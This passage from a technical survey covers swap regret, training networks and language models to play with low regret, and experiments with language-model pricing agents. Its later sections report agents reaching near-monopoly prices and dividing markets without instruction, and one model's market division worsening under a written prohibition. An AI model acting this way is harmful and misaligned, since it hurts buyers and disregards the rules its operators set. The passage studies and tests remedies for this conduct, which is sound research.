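Both measures have efficient algorithms. The first general algorithm for linear swap regret needed at least about $d^8/\epsilon^2$ rounds, where $d$ is now the number of dimensions of the strategy set. *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2026) reduced this to about $d^2/\epsilon^2$ and proved that no algorithm can do better in general. With 100 dimensions and an error of 0.1, the number of rounds falls from $10^{18}$ to $10^6$, ignoring constants. The same algorithm also keeps profile swap regret low.

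It tracks the error, which is the difference between the actual record and an ideal one in which the agent always best-responds. Each round, the agent solves a zero-sum game to find a strategy whose new error cannot point in the same direction as the accumulated error, whatever the opponent does. By Pythagoras's theorem, the accumulated error then grows only as $\sqrt{T}$. To get the best rate, the developer must first rescale the set of strategies, which may be slow to compute.

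### When all agents use the same learning rule

All these rates hold even against a hostile opponent. If every agent runs the same kind of algorithm, each one changes its play gradually, so last round's payoffs are a good forecast of the next round's. Optimistic algorithms use this forecast. *Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (2026) traces the improvement in total external regret from about $T^{1/4}$ in 2015 to a power of $\log T$ in 2021 and a constant independent of $T$ in 2026.

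*Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (2026) gives an explicit limit. With $n$ players and $N$ actions each, external regret per round is at most

$$\frac{96\sqrt{n}\,(2+\log N)}{T}$$

For two sellers with 15 prices, this limit is about $640/T$, so it reaches 0.1 only after 6,400 rounds. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, it takes nearly 40,000 rounds to fall below the ordinary limit for multiplicative weights. The faster rate is therefore useful mainly for errors below about 2%.

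Bounds on swap regret have improved similarly. Pollatos and Marchesi report that in 2026 Mai proved a bound on total swap regret that doesn't grow with the number of rounds, although it does grow as a power of the number of actions. Their algorithm, from November 2026, keeps total linear swap regret in games with many steps to about $n^2M^4\log T$ for $n$ players over $T$ rounds, where $M$ is the largest number of end points in any player's decision tree. By this formula, two players with 100 end points each would need about $10^{11}$ rounds to reach an error of 0.1.

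These rates hold only if every agent uses the same rule, so a developer who controls only one agent cannot count on them. They are more relevant to a company that runs all the agents in a system. They also require full feedback, and it is an open question whether constant external regret is possible under bandit feedback.

### Texts and long plans as actions

A language model that writes 20 tokens (words or parts of words), each from a vocabulary of 100,000, can produce $10^{100}$ texts. If each text counts as an action, Blum–Mansour is infeasible, and TreeSwap needs about $5\times10^{16}$ rounds even for an error of 0.5. With bandit feedback and no useful structure in the payoffs, even low external regret would take about $10^{102}$ rounds. Treating each token as a step in a longer game does not solve the problem, because the decision tree still has $10^{100}$ end points.

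Swap regret is also an unreasonable standard for an agent that never writes the same text twice. A replacement rule can then choose the best text for each round separately, so to have low swap regret, the agent would have to do as well as someone who knew all the payoffs in advance.

The developer can avoid this by grouping texts that have the same effect. In a pricing task, usually only the price named in the text matters, so the agent has 15 actions again and 4,100 rounds may be enough. In the inspection example, every message either reports the fault or does not. Negotiations and long software projects have no obvious short list of actions. The developer would have to decide which differences between plans matter. A grouping that is too coarse would hide mistakes, just as swap regret does not reveal a problem with a hotel that charges 100 every day.

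## Whether a neural network can be trained to have low swap regret

A developer can program the Blum–Mansour algorithm directly for an agent that chooses among 15 prices. But many agents are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training rather than a written rule. Training could give such an agent low regret in two ways. The agent might keep learning while it plays, so that each step of gradient descent also determines its next move. Or training might end before play begins, leaving a network whose fixed weights carry out a low-regret rule by reading the history of play. The theory of the first approach is more complete but does not cover swap regret. The second has a result on swap regret, but only for a very small network that its designers modelled on Blum–Mansour.

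### Gradient descent as a way of playing

An agent that runs online gradient descent stores a probability for each action. After a round of full feedback, it raises each probability by $\eta$ times the payoff that action would have earned, then moves to the nearest set of valid probabilities. Suppose three actions have probability 1/3 each, the first would have earned 1 and the others nothing, and $\eta$ is 0.3. Raising the first gives 0.633, 0.333 and 0.333, and subtracting 0.1 from each makes the sum 1 again. (Most papers state the method in terms of losses, hence "descent". With payoffs the same steps go uphill, so some call it gradient ascent.)

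The method has low external regret because each round of high regret brings the agent closer to the mix of actions it should have played. Let $x^t$ be the agent's probabilities in round $t$, $u^t$ the payoffs of all the actions, and $x^*$ any fixed mix. Then

$$\|x^{t+1}-x^*\|^2 \;\le\; \|x^t-x^*\|^2 - 2\eta\,u^t\cdot(x^*-x^t) + \eta^2\|u^t\|^2$$

The product $u^t\cdot(x^*-x^t)$ is the amount by which $x^*$ beat the agent in that round. Since the distance cannot fall below zero, these amounts cannot stay large for long. Adding up the rounds and choosing the best $\eta$ gives a bound of $\sqrt{2k/T}$ on external regret per round, for $k$ actions with payoffs between 0 and 1. With 15 prices, this bound falls to 1% after 300,000 rounds, compared with 108,000 for multiplicative weights.

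The argument works only if $x^*$ is fixed. Swap regret compares the agent with a mix that changes whenever the agent's own mix changes, so the distances to it do not cancel from one round to the next. Ahunbay and Bichler point out that gradient ascent does not reach correlated equilibrium in general. In some games, its continuous-time version avoids every action that any correlated equilibrium uses. Gradient ascent is also not mean-based, so the convergence theorems for mean-based sellers do not apply to it.

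### Between external and swap regret

Gradient descent does guarantee more than low external regret. Ahunbay and Bichler identified two kinds of replacement rule that cannot have gained an agent much in the long run:

- Choose a set of actions and replace each of them with a random action from outside the set, leaving the other actions alone.
- Choose a ring of actions and replace each one with either of its two neighbours, with equal probability.

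A joint pattern of play is called a semicoarse correlated equilibrium if no rule of either kind would help any player. Every correlated equilibrium meets this condition, and every pattern that meets it is a coarse correlated equilibrium. External regret is the special case where the set contains every action but one.

The first kind of rule is enough for the five-price market. The table compares a price of 6 with a price drawn at random from 2, 3, 4 and 5.

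| Rival's price | Earned by 6 | Earned on average by a random lower price |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.88 |
| 6 | 3 | 3.50 |

The random price does better than 6 whatever the rival charges, so a seller running gradient descent must almost stop charging 6. Once both sellers have, a random choice among 2, 3 and 4 beats 5, then a random choice between 2 and 3 beats 4, and finally 2 beats 3. Two such sellers therefore end up at the competitive price, and the pattern of sixes and twos cannot last. The elimination procedure for domination-avoiding learners removed nothing in this market because it only compared single prices with each other.

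This gain is small, however, and depends on where the list of prices starts. Against a rival who also charges 6, the random price earns 3.5 only because the list starts at 2. If it started one small step above cost, the lower prices would average exactly half of the top price, which is what a seller earns by sharing the sale at the top price. The rule would then gain nothing against that rival. Ahunbay and Bichler's theorem therefore needs a further condition. If at least two firms share the lowest cost and profit is a strictly concave function of price, as it is under linear demand, only Nash equilibrium prices remain possible. If profit is instead linear in price up to the highest price, as it is when demand is constant, the theorem needs three firms with the lowest cost.

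In the two-firm case with constant demand, the outcome can depend on how the developer lists the prices. Ahunbay and Bichler computed this for the equivalent auction with two bidders and 50 steps between the lowest and highest bid. With evenly spaced bids, some semicoarse equilibria were far from the Nash equilibrium. When they spaced low bids more closely, which corresponds to offering more high prices than low ones, the bids gathered near the Nash equilibrium. A randomly chosen lower price is then higher on average, so undercutting is more profitable. External and swap regret don't have this weakness, since adding copies of an action leaves them unchanged.

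Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Regret and Proximal Correlated Equilibria*, extended the guarantee to a much larger family of replacement rules. Each rule in the family comes from some function $f$ that assigns a cost to every mix of actions. The rule replaces the agent's mix $x$ with

$$\mathrm{prox}_f(x) = \arg\min_{x'}\Bigl\{f(x') + \tfrac12\|x'-x\|^2\Bigr\}$$

which is a mix that has a low cost and is not too far from $x$. If $f$ is infinite everywhere except at one point, the rule always goes to that point, and the resulting regret is external regret. If $f$ is quadratic, the rules include those of the semicoarse test.

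Cai and colleagues proved that ordinary gradient descent has low regret against all these rules at once, with the same bound as for external regret. They use the usual proof but track $M_f(x)$, the smallest value of the expression in braces, instead of the distance to a fixed $x^*$. If $p^t$ is the replacement for $x^t$, then $p^t$ is also a candidate in the next round's minimisation, so $M_f(x^{t+1})$ is at most $f(p^t)+\frac12\|x^{t+1}-p^t\|^2$. The usual inequality for one step then shows that $M_f$ falls by about $\eta$ times the regret in that round. The total fall in $M_f$ is bounded even if the replacement moves between rounds.

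To see what the larger family adds, suppose two rock-paper-scissors players always make the same move as each other, playing each of the three a third of the time. A semicoarse rule that exchanges rock and paper wins when both players would have played rock but loses just as much when both would have played paper. The other semicoarse rules also break even, so the pattern passes the semicoarse test. Proximal regret allows a rule that switches, a third of the time, to the move that beats the one the player was about to make, which would gain 1/3 a round. Swap regret also allows switching to the winning move every time, which proximal regret does not, and this would gain 1 a round.

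All these theorems assume that the agent's payoff is a concave function of the numbers that gradient descent adjusts. This is true when those numbers are the probabilities themselves, but generally false when they are the weights of a neural network, because the probabilities depend on the weights in a complicated way. Ahunbay and Bichler cite a result for games without concave payoffs, but it limits only the gain from small changes of strategy. This theory therefore does not guarantee low external regret, let alone low swap regret, for a seller that retrains a network after every sale.

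### Regret as a training loss

A network with fixed weights can still adapt if it receives the payoffs of all past rounds as input and returns a new mix of actions each time. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, proposed training such a network directly on its regret. The trainer samples many sequences of payoffs, lets the network choose a mix in every round, and calculates its external regret at the end. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights $\phi$ to reduce the regret loss

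$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[h\bigl(\text{total regret of the network with weights }\phi\bigr)\bigr]$$

where $h$ is a convex function such as the square. Suppose the first of two actions pays 1 in both rounds of a sequence and the second pays nothing. A network that gives the first action probability 0.5 and then 0.7 earns 1.2 instead of 2, so its squared regret is 0.64. Training would push the second probability up on histories like this one. Nobody has to label the right action in advance, because the payoffs determine the regret.

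In the main theoretical setting, the payoffs are independent random numbers with mean zero, so every strategy earns zero on average and has the same expected regret. The network would therefore have nothing to learn if the loss did not square the regret. With the square, training favours networks whose regret varies little, meaning those that tend to earn more in the sequences where the best fixed action earns a lot. A network can achieve this by leaning towards actions that have done well so far, but if it leans too far, its own earnings vary more, which raises the loss again.

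Park and colleagues proved that for one simple kind of network, minimising this loss produces a version of follow the regularised leader, a family of low-regret algorithms that includes multiplicative weights. But their proof required correcting the network's output after training, and it covered only strategies that are points in a ball. They conjectured, but did not prove, the result for strategies that are probabilities.

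Park and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model*, took up that case. Self-attention is the component with which language models combine information from different parts of their input. In the simplified linear form that Park and Ozdaglar study, one layer adds up a contribution from each past round to give every action a score, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. With suitable weights, the score is just $\eta$ times the action's total past payoff, and the network plays

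$$x^{t}(a) \;\propto\; \exp\Bigl(\eta\sum_{s<t}u^s(a)\Bigr)$$

This is multiplicative weights with a factor of $e^{\eta u}$ per round. Park and Ozdaglar proved that these weights are a stationary point of the squared regret loss for some $\eta$ of about $1/\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. At a stationary point, a small change in any weight has no first-order effect on the loss, so gradient descent that starts there stays there. They used symmetry to show that only changes in $\eta$ could have a first-order effect, then showed that the loss falls as $\eta$ rises from near zero and increases again once $\eta$ is large enough. Its slope must therefore be zero at some value in between.

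The theorem does not prove that training reaches this point. Park and Ozdaglar showed that there is a local minimum at this point when only $\eta$ can vary, but when all the weights can vary it might be a saddle, from which some changes would lower the loss further. They therefore trained the network from random starting weights in three separate runs, with three actions and 20 rounds, and compared it with multiplicative weights on 4,096 new sequences. At the best-fitting rate, $\eta = 0.446$, matching the algorithm exactly would require moving an average of only 2.71% of the network's probability.

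That rate is also a limitation for a developer, because a single set of weights has only one learning rate, chosen for a run of 20 rounds. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the standard bound on the regret of multiplicative weights with a constant rate is $\ln k/(\eta T)+\eta/8$ per round, which levels off at about 0.056 however long the agent plays. A network for a market where prices change thousands of times would need training on much longer runs or a way to lower its own rate.

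Park and Ozdaglar also trained ordinary non-linear networks with two and four layers. On new sequences in which one action was better on average, the networks' regret after 20 rounds was about 0.22 per round, compared with 0.35 for choosing at random. Nobody has shown which algorithm, if any, these deeper networks carry out.

### One attention head per action

External regret was the easier half of the problem. For swap regret, Park and Ozdaglar built the structure of the Blum–Mansour algorithm into the network. An attention layer can have several heads, which process the same input in parallel with different weights. Their network has one head for each action, in place of the separate copies of a low-regret algorithm. Every round has three steps:

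1. The network multiplies each payoff by the probability of each action, which gives $k^2$ numbers for $k$ actions. All the heads receive these numbers for every past round.
2. Each head recommends a mix of actions through its own softmax.
3. A fixed-point layer finds the stationary distribution of the matrix of recommendations, by starting from any mix and applying the matrix repeatedly until the result stops changing.

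The softmax gives every action a positive probability, so the matrix has exactly one stationary distribution, which changes smoothly with the weights. A trainer could therefore run gradient descent through the fixed-point layer. Park and Ozdaglar mention a known formula that avoids the layer, but it requires $k^{k-1}$ parameters for $k$ actions, or about $3\times10^{16}$ for 15 prices.

The swap-regret loss adds up the external regrets of all the heads and squares the total. Write $q_i^t$ for the mix that head $i$ recommends in round $t$ and $v_i^t$ for the payoffs assigned to it. The loss is

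$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(v_i^t(a)-q_i^t\cdot v_i^t\bigr)\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

In real play, $v_i^t$ is the payoff vector times the probability of action $i$, and the sum in brackets is exactly the agent's swap regret. Park and Ozdaglar proved that the loss has a stationary point at which head $i$ runs multiplicative weights on $v_i$ alone. At that point, the network with its fixed-point layer is the Blum–Mansour algorithm. If every agent in a game used it with a learning rate suited to the length of play, their record of play would approach a correlated equilibrium.

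The result is weaker than it may sound. During training, the payoffs $v_i^t$ are independent random numbers, not products of the network's own probabilities with a common set of payoffs. The loss does not include the fixed-point layer, which Park and Ozdaglar attach after training. So training gives the $k$ heads low external regret on separate streams of random payoffs, and the network's design turns that into low swap regret.

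The mismatch made each head's learned weights too small in the experiment, because the payoffs a head receives in play are scaled down by a probability. Park and Ozdaglar multiplied the weights by the number of actions to compensate. They then let trained networks play a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes, whose equilibrium probabilities are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The table shows how much a player could still have gained per round after 20 rounds.

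| | By the best replacement of one action | By the best replacement of every action |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform play | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Trained network, weights scaled up | 0.063 | 0.096 |
| Trained network, weights as learned | 0.097 | 0.163 |

The second figure for uniform play comes from its external regret, which was 0.111 here, because an agent that always plays the same mix of actions has no more swap regret than external regret. On the first measure, the scaled network is 44% better than uniform play and almost equal to the hand-written Blum–Mansour algorithm, at 0.062. On the second, which is swap regret proper, it is only 14% better, and without the scaling it is worse than uniform play.

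Much of this gap probably comes from the experiment's small number of rounds. Blum–Mansour itself needs about 330 rounds to bring swap regret down to 0.1 with three actions, by the usual formula and ignoring constants. The experiment is good evidence that training can find weights close to the algorithm's, but it is not evidence that the trained network has low swap regret over the thousands of rounds a pricing agent would play, or against a rival that tries to exploit the difference between the network and the algorithm.

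The network also becomes much larger as the number of actions grows. Each head has a matrix with $k^3$ entries, so the heads together have $k^4$, which is 81 for three actions, 50,625 for 15 prices and 100 million for 100 actions. The proofs require full feedback, random Gaussian payoffs in training and a single linear attention layer. Park and Ozdaglar list bandit feedback, deeper networks and language models among the open problems. For a developer with a short list of prices, the algorithm provides most of what the network does, with a firmer guarantee. The network is valuable because it shows that swap regret can serve as a training signal, which would matter most for agents whose rules nobody could write by hand.

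### Fine-tuning language models on low-regret play

Regret loss is hard to apply to language models because they choose actions by sampling text one token at a time, and the trainer cannot simply run gradient descent through the sampling. *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents* (Park, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method. The model plays each of many practice problems several times, explaining its reasoning. The trainer fine-tunes the model to imitate the runs with the lowest external regret, including their reasoning, then repeats the process with the improved model. The trainer can calculate regret because it generated the payoffs, but the finished model does not need this information.

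Picking the best runs can select lucky ones, in which regret is low because the model happened to guess the best action at the start. The model cannot learn to imitate that luck, because it has no way to foresee it. If it is trained to match the action that turned out best, the closest it can come is to predict that action from the payoffs so far. Park and colleagues proved that in an idealised version, with a single attention layer and unlimited practice runs, this leads to the follow-the-regularised-leader algorithm.

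With full feedback, the method reduced average regret in every case they report in detail. They trained Gemma-2-9b-it, a small open model, on runs of 25 rounds with three actions and tested it on runs of 50 rounds. They trained GPT-4o mini on runs of 15 rounds and tested it on runs of 25. The table shows total regret at the end of the test, with follow-the-regularised-leader for comparison.

| Model and payoffs | Before | After | Follow the regularised leader |
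|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Gaussian | 20.6 | 20.5 | 28.0 |
| Gemma, uniform | 28.5 | 12.1 | 38.9 |
| Gemma, wave-shaped trend | 18.0 | 13.3 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4o mini, Gaussian | 27.4 | 25.6 | 27.2 |
| GPT-4o mini, uniform | 22.3 | 17.1 | 24.2 |
| GPT-4o mini, wave-shaped trend | 11.2 | 9.8 | 11.3 |

On average, the trained models did better than the algorithm in most of these tests. But a guarantee of low regret must hold even for the worst sequence. The trained Gemma model's highest regret on uniform payoffs was 122, down from 227 before training but still more than twice the algorithm's 55. The trained GPT-4o mini's highest regret was 39.7, almost equal to the algorithm's 39.2 in that comparison.

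The evidence is weaker under bandit feedback. Average regret grew more slowly after training, and the highest regret fell by 11% to 18%, but the change in final regret was not statistically significant at the 5% level for Gemma (p = 0.28), Qwen3-8B, another open model (p = 0.28), or GPT-4o mini (p = 0.089). The trained models' choices still showed some signs of improvement. In one example, after 95 rounds and another good result from the best option, the original GPT-4o mini cut that option's probability from 0.89 to 0.84 to explore, while the trained model raised it to 0.94.

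These experiments concern only external regret. The same procedure could rank runs by swap regret, but Park and colleagues did not try this. In their main tests, random processes, not other agents, determined the payoffs. A model that has learned to do well against such payoffs may behave differently in a market where rivals respond to its prices. Even if its external regret stayed low there, prices could still be high.

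Another common approach is to train a model to imitate optimal decisions. In *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making*, Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian (2026) fine-tuned language models on solver-generated examples of the best course of action in each problem. In long problems, this roughly halved the gap between the model's results and the best possible ones. Such training teaches a model to give up reward now for more later. That is useful for planning medical treatment, one of their intended applications, but the same kind of foresight can help competing sellers keep prices high.

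### Whether ordinary training gives calibrated forecasts

A developer who uses the network only to forecast the rival's price doesn't need to train it on regret, but does need to know whether ordinary training makes its forecasts calibrated.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) give a partial answer in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* A proper loss is one that a forecaster minimises on average by reporting the true probability, such as the squared gap between forecast and outcome. They show that a network's forecasts are nearly calibrated if no simple adjustment of its output would reduce such a loss by much. For example, if a network's forecasts of rain are all ten percentage points too low, adding ten points to each would reduce the loss.

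The general statement uses a smoothed measure of calibration error. Let $p$ be the forecast, $y$ the outcome (0 or 1), and $w$ any function with values between −1 and 1 that changes no faster than $p$ does. The error $\epsilon$ is the largest average value of $w(p)(y-p)$ over all such functions. Changing each forecast from $p$ to $p+\epsilon w(p)$, using the $w$ that gives this largest average, reduces the average squared loss by at least $2\epsilon^2-\epsilon^2=\epsilon^2$. So if no smooth adjustment can reduce the loss by more than 0.0001, the error is at most 0.01. A somewhat larger network could make the adjustment in its extra layers. This suggests that networks should be close to calibrated once making them larger no longer reduces the loss.

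Smoothed calibration does not protect a seller that always charges the exact best response, as the example of the 49% and 51% forecasts showed.

Language models fit this account fairly well until developers train them further. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) showed that the model's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely after initial training, which uses a proper loss, but much less closely after later training that included reinforcement learning. A reward that depends only on whether the answer is right gives the model no incentive to state its confidence accurately. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2025) added a penalty equal to the squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the result. In its experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while the version with the penalty improved it without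 reducing accuracy. The loss of calibration therefore seems to come from the choice of reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

Both the theory and these tests concern questions whose answers don't depend on the forecaster. But a rival may change its prices in response to the seller's, and a forecaster calibrated on last year's data can then be wrong every day. Gradient descent offers some protection if the forecaster keeps learning. Suppose a seller wants an upper limit that the rival's price will stay below on 90% of days. It raises the limit by $0.9\eta$ after each day the price exceeds it and lowers it by $0.1\eta$ after every other day, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the limit stays within a bounded range, the rises and falls must nearly cancel over many days, so the price exceeds the limit on about 10% of days whatever the rival does. Cai and colleagues trace this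 property to proximal regret and note that low external regret alone does not guarantee it.

But the guarantee holds only on average over all days, whereas low swap regret requires the forecasts to be right for each price the seller chooses, on the days it chooses that price. If the rival charges 6 on a tenth of days and 2 on the rest, a constant upper limit of 3 is correct on exactly 90% of days, but the seller can't use it to predict when the rival will charge 6.

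## How language models behave in repeated games

A general-purpose language model can set prices without any training for the task. Its weights stay fixed, and it adapts only through in-context learning, using the history in its prompt. This does not guarantee low regret of any kind, although models often had low external regret when payoffs were random. In markets, the same model has charged close to the competitive price in some set-ups and close to the monopoly price in others.

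### Regret on random and hostile payoffs

In the 2024 paper that introduced regret loss, Park and colleagues also measured the external regret of existing models, all of them now old. They mainly tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o, with some tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral-8x7b and Llama-3-70B. In each round, the prompt, which did not mention regret, listed the loss each of two actions would have incurred in every earlier round, and the model replied with a probability for each action.

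The losses were random, followed a straight trend, or rose and fell in a wave. In most cases regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, and GPT-4 sometimes did better than tuned versions of follow-the-regularised-leader and follow-the-perturbed-leader. With only two actions, low external regret implies low swap regret, so these results are also weak evidence about swap regret.

Results were weaker in longer runs. Over 500 rounds of uniformly random losses, with only the running totals in the prompt, GPT-4o's total regret over $T$ rounds grew roughly as $T^{0.85}$, compared with $T^{0.6}$ for the follow-the-regularised-leader algorithm. At those rates, GPT-4o needs about 100 times as many rounds to halve its regret per round, while the algorithm needs about six times as many.

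GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo did poorly on two other loss sequences. In one, the better action alternated from round to round, with some noise in the losses. GPT-4 had easily spotted the pattern when the alternation was regular, but with noise, Park and colleagues could not rule out regret that grew in proportion to the number of rounds. In the other, an adversary looked at the model's probabilities each round and gave a loss of 10 to the likelier action and 0 to the other. A model can keep its regret low against this adversary only by keeping the two probabilities close to equal. If it puts 0.8 on one action every round, its expected loss is 8 a round. The losses of the two actions add up to 10 each round, so the better fixed action loses at most 5 a round on average, and the model's regret is at least 3 a round.

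Park and colleagues also had models play one another in six standard types of game and 100 randomly generated games with three or four players. Regret again grew slowly, and was often lower than the algorithms'. But each model saw only the payoffs its own actions would have earned, not the other players' moves. In the pricing experiments that followed, models usually saw their rivals' prices, which mattered a great deal.

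### The wording of the prompt

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices in the market model used by Calvano and colleagues, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.93. Each agent saw its cost, the last 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous period. They told every agent to make long-run profit its top priority. In one version of the prompt, they added that the agent should not "take actions which undermine profitability". In another, they encouraged risky experiments and pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually leads to more sales.

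Each version had 21 runs of 300 periods. Prices ended above the competitive level under both versions, but they were much higher under the first, and some were above the monopoly price. Neither version included an instruction to collude.

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The prompt wording shifted prices in the same direction, but prices were lower. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs under the profitability prompt, compared with 29% under the undercutting prompt.

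Fish and colleagues attribute the high prices to rewards and punishments. As Garra describes, they reset finished runs to an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with text expressing concern about a price war. The agent then charged more. They also estimated how an agent's price depended on the previous period's prices. Under the profitability prompt, it moved by 0.103 for each one-unit change in the rival's last price and by 0.484 for each one-unit change in its own. If a rival permanently cut its price by 1, the agent would therefore eventually cut its own by $0.103/(1-0.484)$, or about 0.2.

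A reaction this weak would not deter undercutting. At the monopoly price, each seller earns about 33.8 a period. A seller that cut its price to 1.66 would earn 41.2 at first and 39.2 once its rival had fully adjusted. A large cut might provoke a stronger reaction than the ordinary price movements in the data did, but the estimates do not show a punishment that makes high prices worth keeping.

In Garra's runs, the reaction was slow but eventually almost complete, so a patient seller could have lost by undercutting. However, agents given the undercutting prompt responded more strongly to their rivals and still charged less. The instructions therefore seem to explain the price difference better than punishment does.

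Regret in these markets can be small even when prices are well above competitive. In Garra's seven baseline runs at a single price scale, the average price under the profitability prompt was 1.73, 57% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. If both sellers had charged 1.73 in every period, each would have earned 31.2 per period. A seller that switched to the best fixed price, about 1.58, while its rival stayed at 1.73 would have earned 33.4. External and swap regret would therefore both be 2.2 per period, or 7% of profit. Under the undercutting prompt, where prices averaged 1.40, the same calculation gives about 1%. Sellers under either prompt would pass a test that tolerated an error of 10% of profit. Regret is small because the products differ, so a seller that undercuts its rival wins only some of the rival's customers.

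Garra then tried three ways of lowering prices under the profitability prompt. A warning that the market was monitored reduced them from 57% to 24% of the way to the monopoly price. Deducting expected damages for past overcharging from the agents' profits reduced prices to 8%. The agents did not know the damages formula, and their notes gave no clear sign that they had recognised a regulator, so they probably responded only to the lower profits. Adding a third seller that chose random prices near the old competitive level led both original agents to price below the competitive level for the new market. Each treatment had only seven runs per prompt.

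### What the model can see

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested Gemini 3 Flash in a market where the seller with the lower price gets every buyer, and sellers with equal prices split them. Each unit costs the seller 0.10, buyers pay up to 0.36, and 1,000 units can be sold each period, so a monopolist would earn 260 per period. With two sellers and a grid of 21 prices, the equilibrium prices are the lowest three, 0.100, 0.113 and 0.126. The table compares two setups of the model, called here the record agent and the summary agent.

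| | Record agent | Summary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | One price every period | Probabilities for the 21 prices every 25 periods |
| Information | Both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits, period by period | A summary of its own results at each price |
| Prompt | Long-run profit comes first | Neutral |
| Average price against a copy of itself | 0.322 | 0.113 |
| Joint profit as a share of monopoly profit | 85% | 5% |

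To find out which difference mattered, Bichler and colleagues reused Calvano and colleagues' market and changed the record agent's set-up step by step, running each version five times. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the original agents reached 0.97. Asking the agents to choose a price from a list, or to give probabilities, did not lower this. Hiding the rival's price lowered it to 0.56, summarising the history to 0.53, and doing both to 0.31. Agents that also gave probabilities and decided only every 50 periods reached 0.14, even though they still had the profitability prompt. The instructions therefore have a strong effect only when the model has the information to act on them.

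Regret fell along with prices. Bichler and colleagues calculated how much more the two sellers together could have earned per period if each had charged the best fixed price against the other's recent prices. When prices are steady, this amount is nearly the sum of the sellers' external regrets. It was between 14 and 18 for the high-price versions, whose joint profit was about 67, and 0.8 for the version with the lowest prices.

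The summary agent also played 2,000-period runs against Exp3, upper confidence bound, a bandit version of Blum–Mansour and PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Its measured external regret was lower than its opponents' by an average of 17 a period, or 6.5% of monopoly profit. It earned 71% to 72% of the sellers' joint profit, mostly by undercutting algorithms that were still exploring.

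Bichler and colleagues calculated swap regret when choosing among 14 candidate set-ups, but they report only how the set-ups ranked, not how large their swap regret was. The scores imply that the summary agent came first or second. But its average price when it played a copy of itself was 0.113, and if two sellers both charge that price, each earns 6.5 a period and could not have earned more at any other price on the grid.

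Two summary agents also reached this region within 2,000 periods, whereas two copies of the bandit version of Blum–Mansour needed about four million. The language model can use the order of prices. If it sells nothing at 0.20, it can infer that it would also have sold nothing at 0.25. A standard bandit algorithm treats prices as unrelated and has to try them all.

The summary agent's speed comes with no guarantee of low regret. Bichler and colleagues built a simple program that imitates the agent's decisions, and proved that the program's external regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In one version, a rival charges one step below the maximum price until the program settles one step below the rival. The rival then raises its price to the maximum and keeps it there. The program may never try the next price up, in which case it loses 5% of the monopoly profit every period from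 then on. The proof covers only the imitation, but a language model that searches mainly around and below its current price could fail in the same way.

### A regret check on two language models

In another run, a record agent faced a summary agent that decided every period and could also see its rival's prices. During the last 100 of 300 periods, the record agent always charged 0.36. The summary agent matched it in two thirds of those periods and charged one grid step lower, 0.347, in the rest. A tie at 0.36 earns each seller 130, and a seller that undercuts at 0.347 earns 247. The table gives both agents' regret against the 21 grid prices.

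| Per period | Record agent | Summary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | 86.7 | 169.0 |
| Best fixed price in hindsight | 0.334 | 0.347 |
| Profit at that price | 234.0 | 247.0 |
| External regret | 147.3 | 78.0 |
| Swap regret | 147.3 | 78.0 |

The regrets are 57% and 30% of the monopoly profit, so both agents clearly fail. The record agent's two figures are equal because it used only one price. The summary agent's two figures are equal because 0.347 was already its best price in the periods when the agent charged it.

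This stretch of play would also fail the other tests. In each of the 100 periods, either agent would have earned more by charging 0.347 than by charging 0.36, and a domination-avoiding learner would eventually have acted on that. A seller that best-responds to calibrated forecasts could not behave this way either, because 0.36, like the price of 6 in the five-price market, is never a best response.

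Punishment does not explain these prices well, because the record agent stayed at 0.36 however often its rival undercut it. It may have kept its price high to encourage its rival to charge more, but it was giving up most of the profit. The summary agent could perhaps have undercut in every period without the record agent reacting, though we cannot tell from this run.

Other single runs ended with all the agents at the maximum price. With four record agents, each earned 65 a period but could have earned 247 by undercutting, a regret of 182. But in a three-seller market with one record agent and two summary agents, prices fell to about the competitive level. Single runs cannot show how often either outcome occurs.

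### Dividing a market

Sellers can also coordinate by dividing products between them. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studied two firms that each choose how much to produce of two products, whose prices fall as total output rises. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash played the firms, in same-model and mixed pairs, with 90 runs for each set of rules. Each run was graded from 0 to 4 by how far the firms' specialisation and the markets' concentration exceeded their equilibrium levels.

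Half the runs without any rules received the most severe grade. A written prohibition in the prompt lowered that share only to 44%, and it made GPT-5 Mini's average grade worse. The share was 5.6% under a system that detected market division and imposed warnings, fines and suspensions. The first two results suggest that the firms divided the market without being told to, and that a written prohibition did not reliably stop them.

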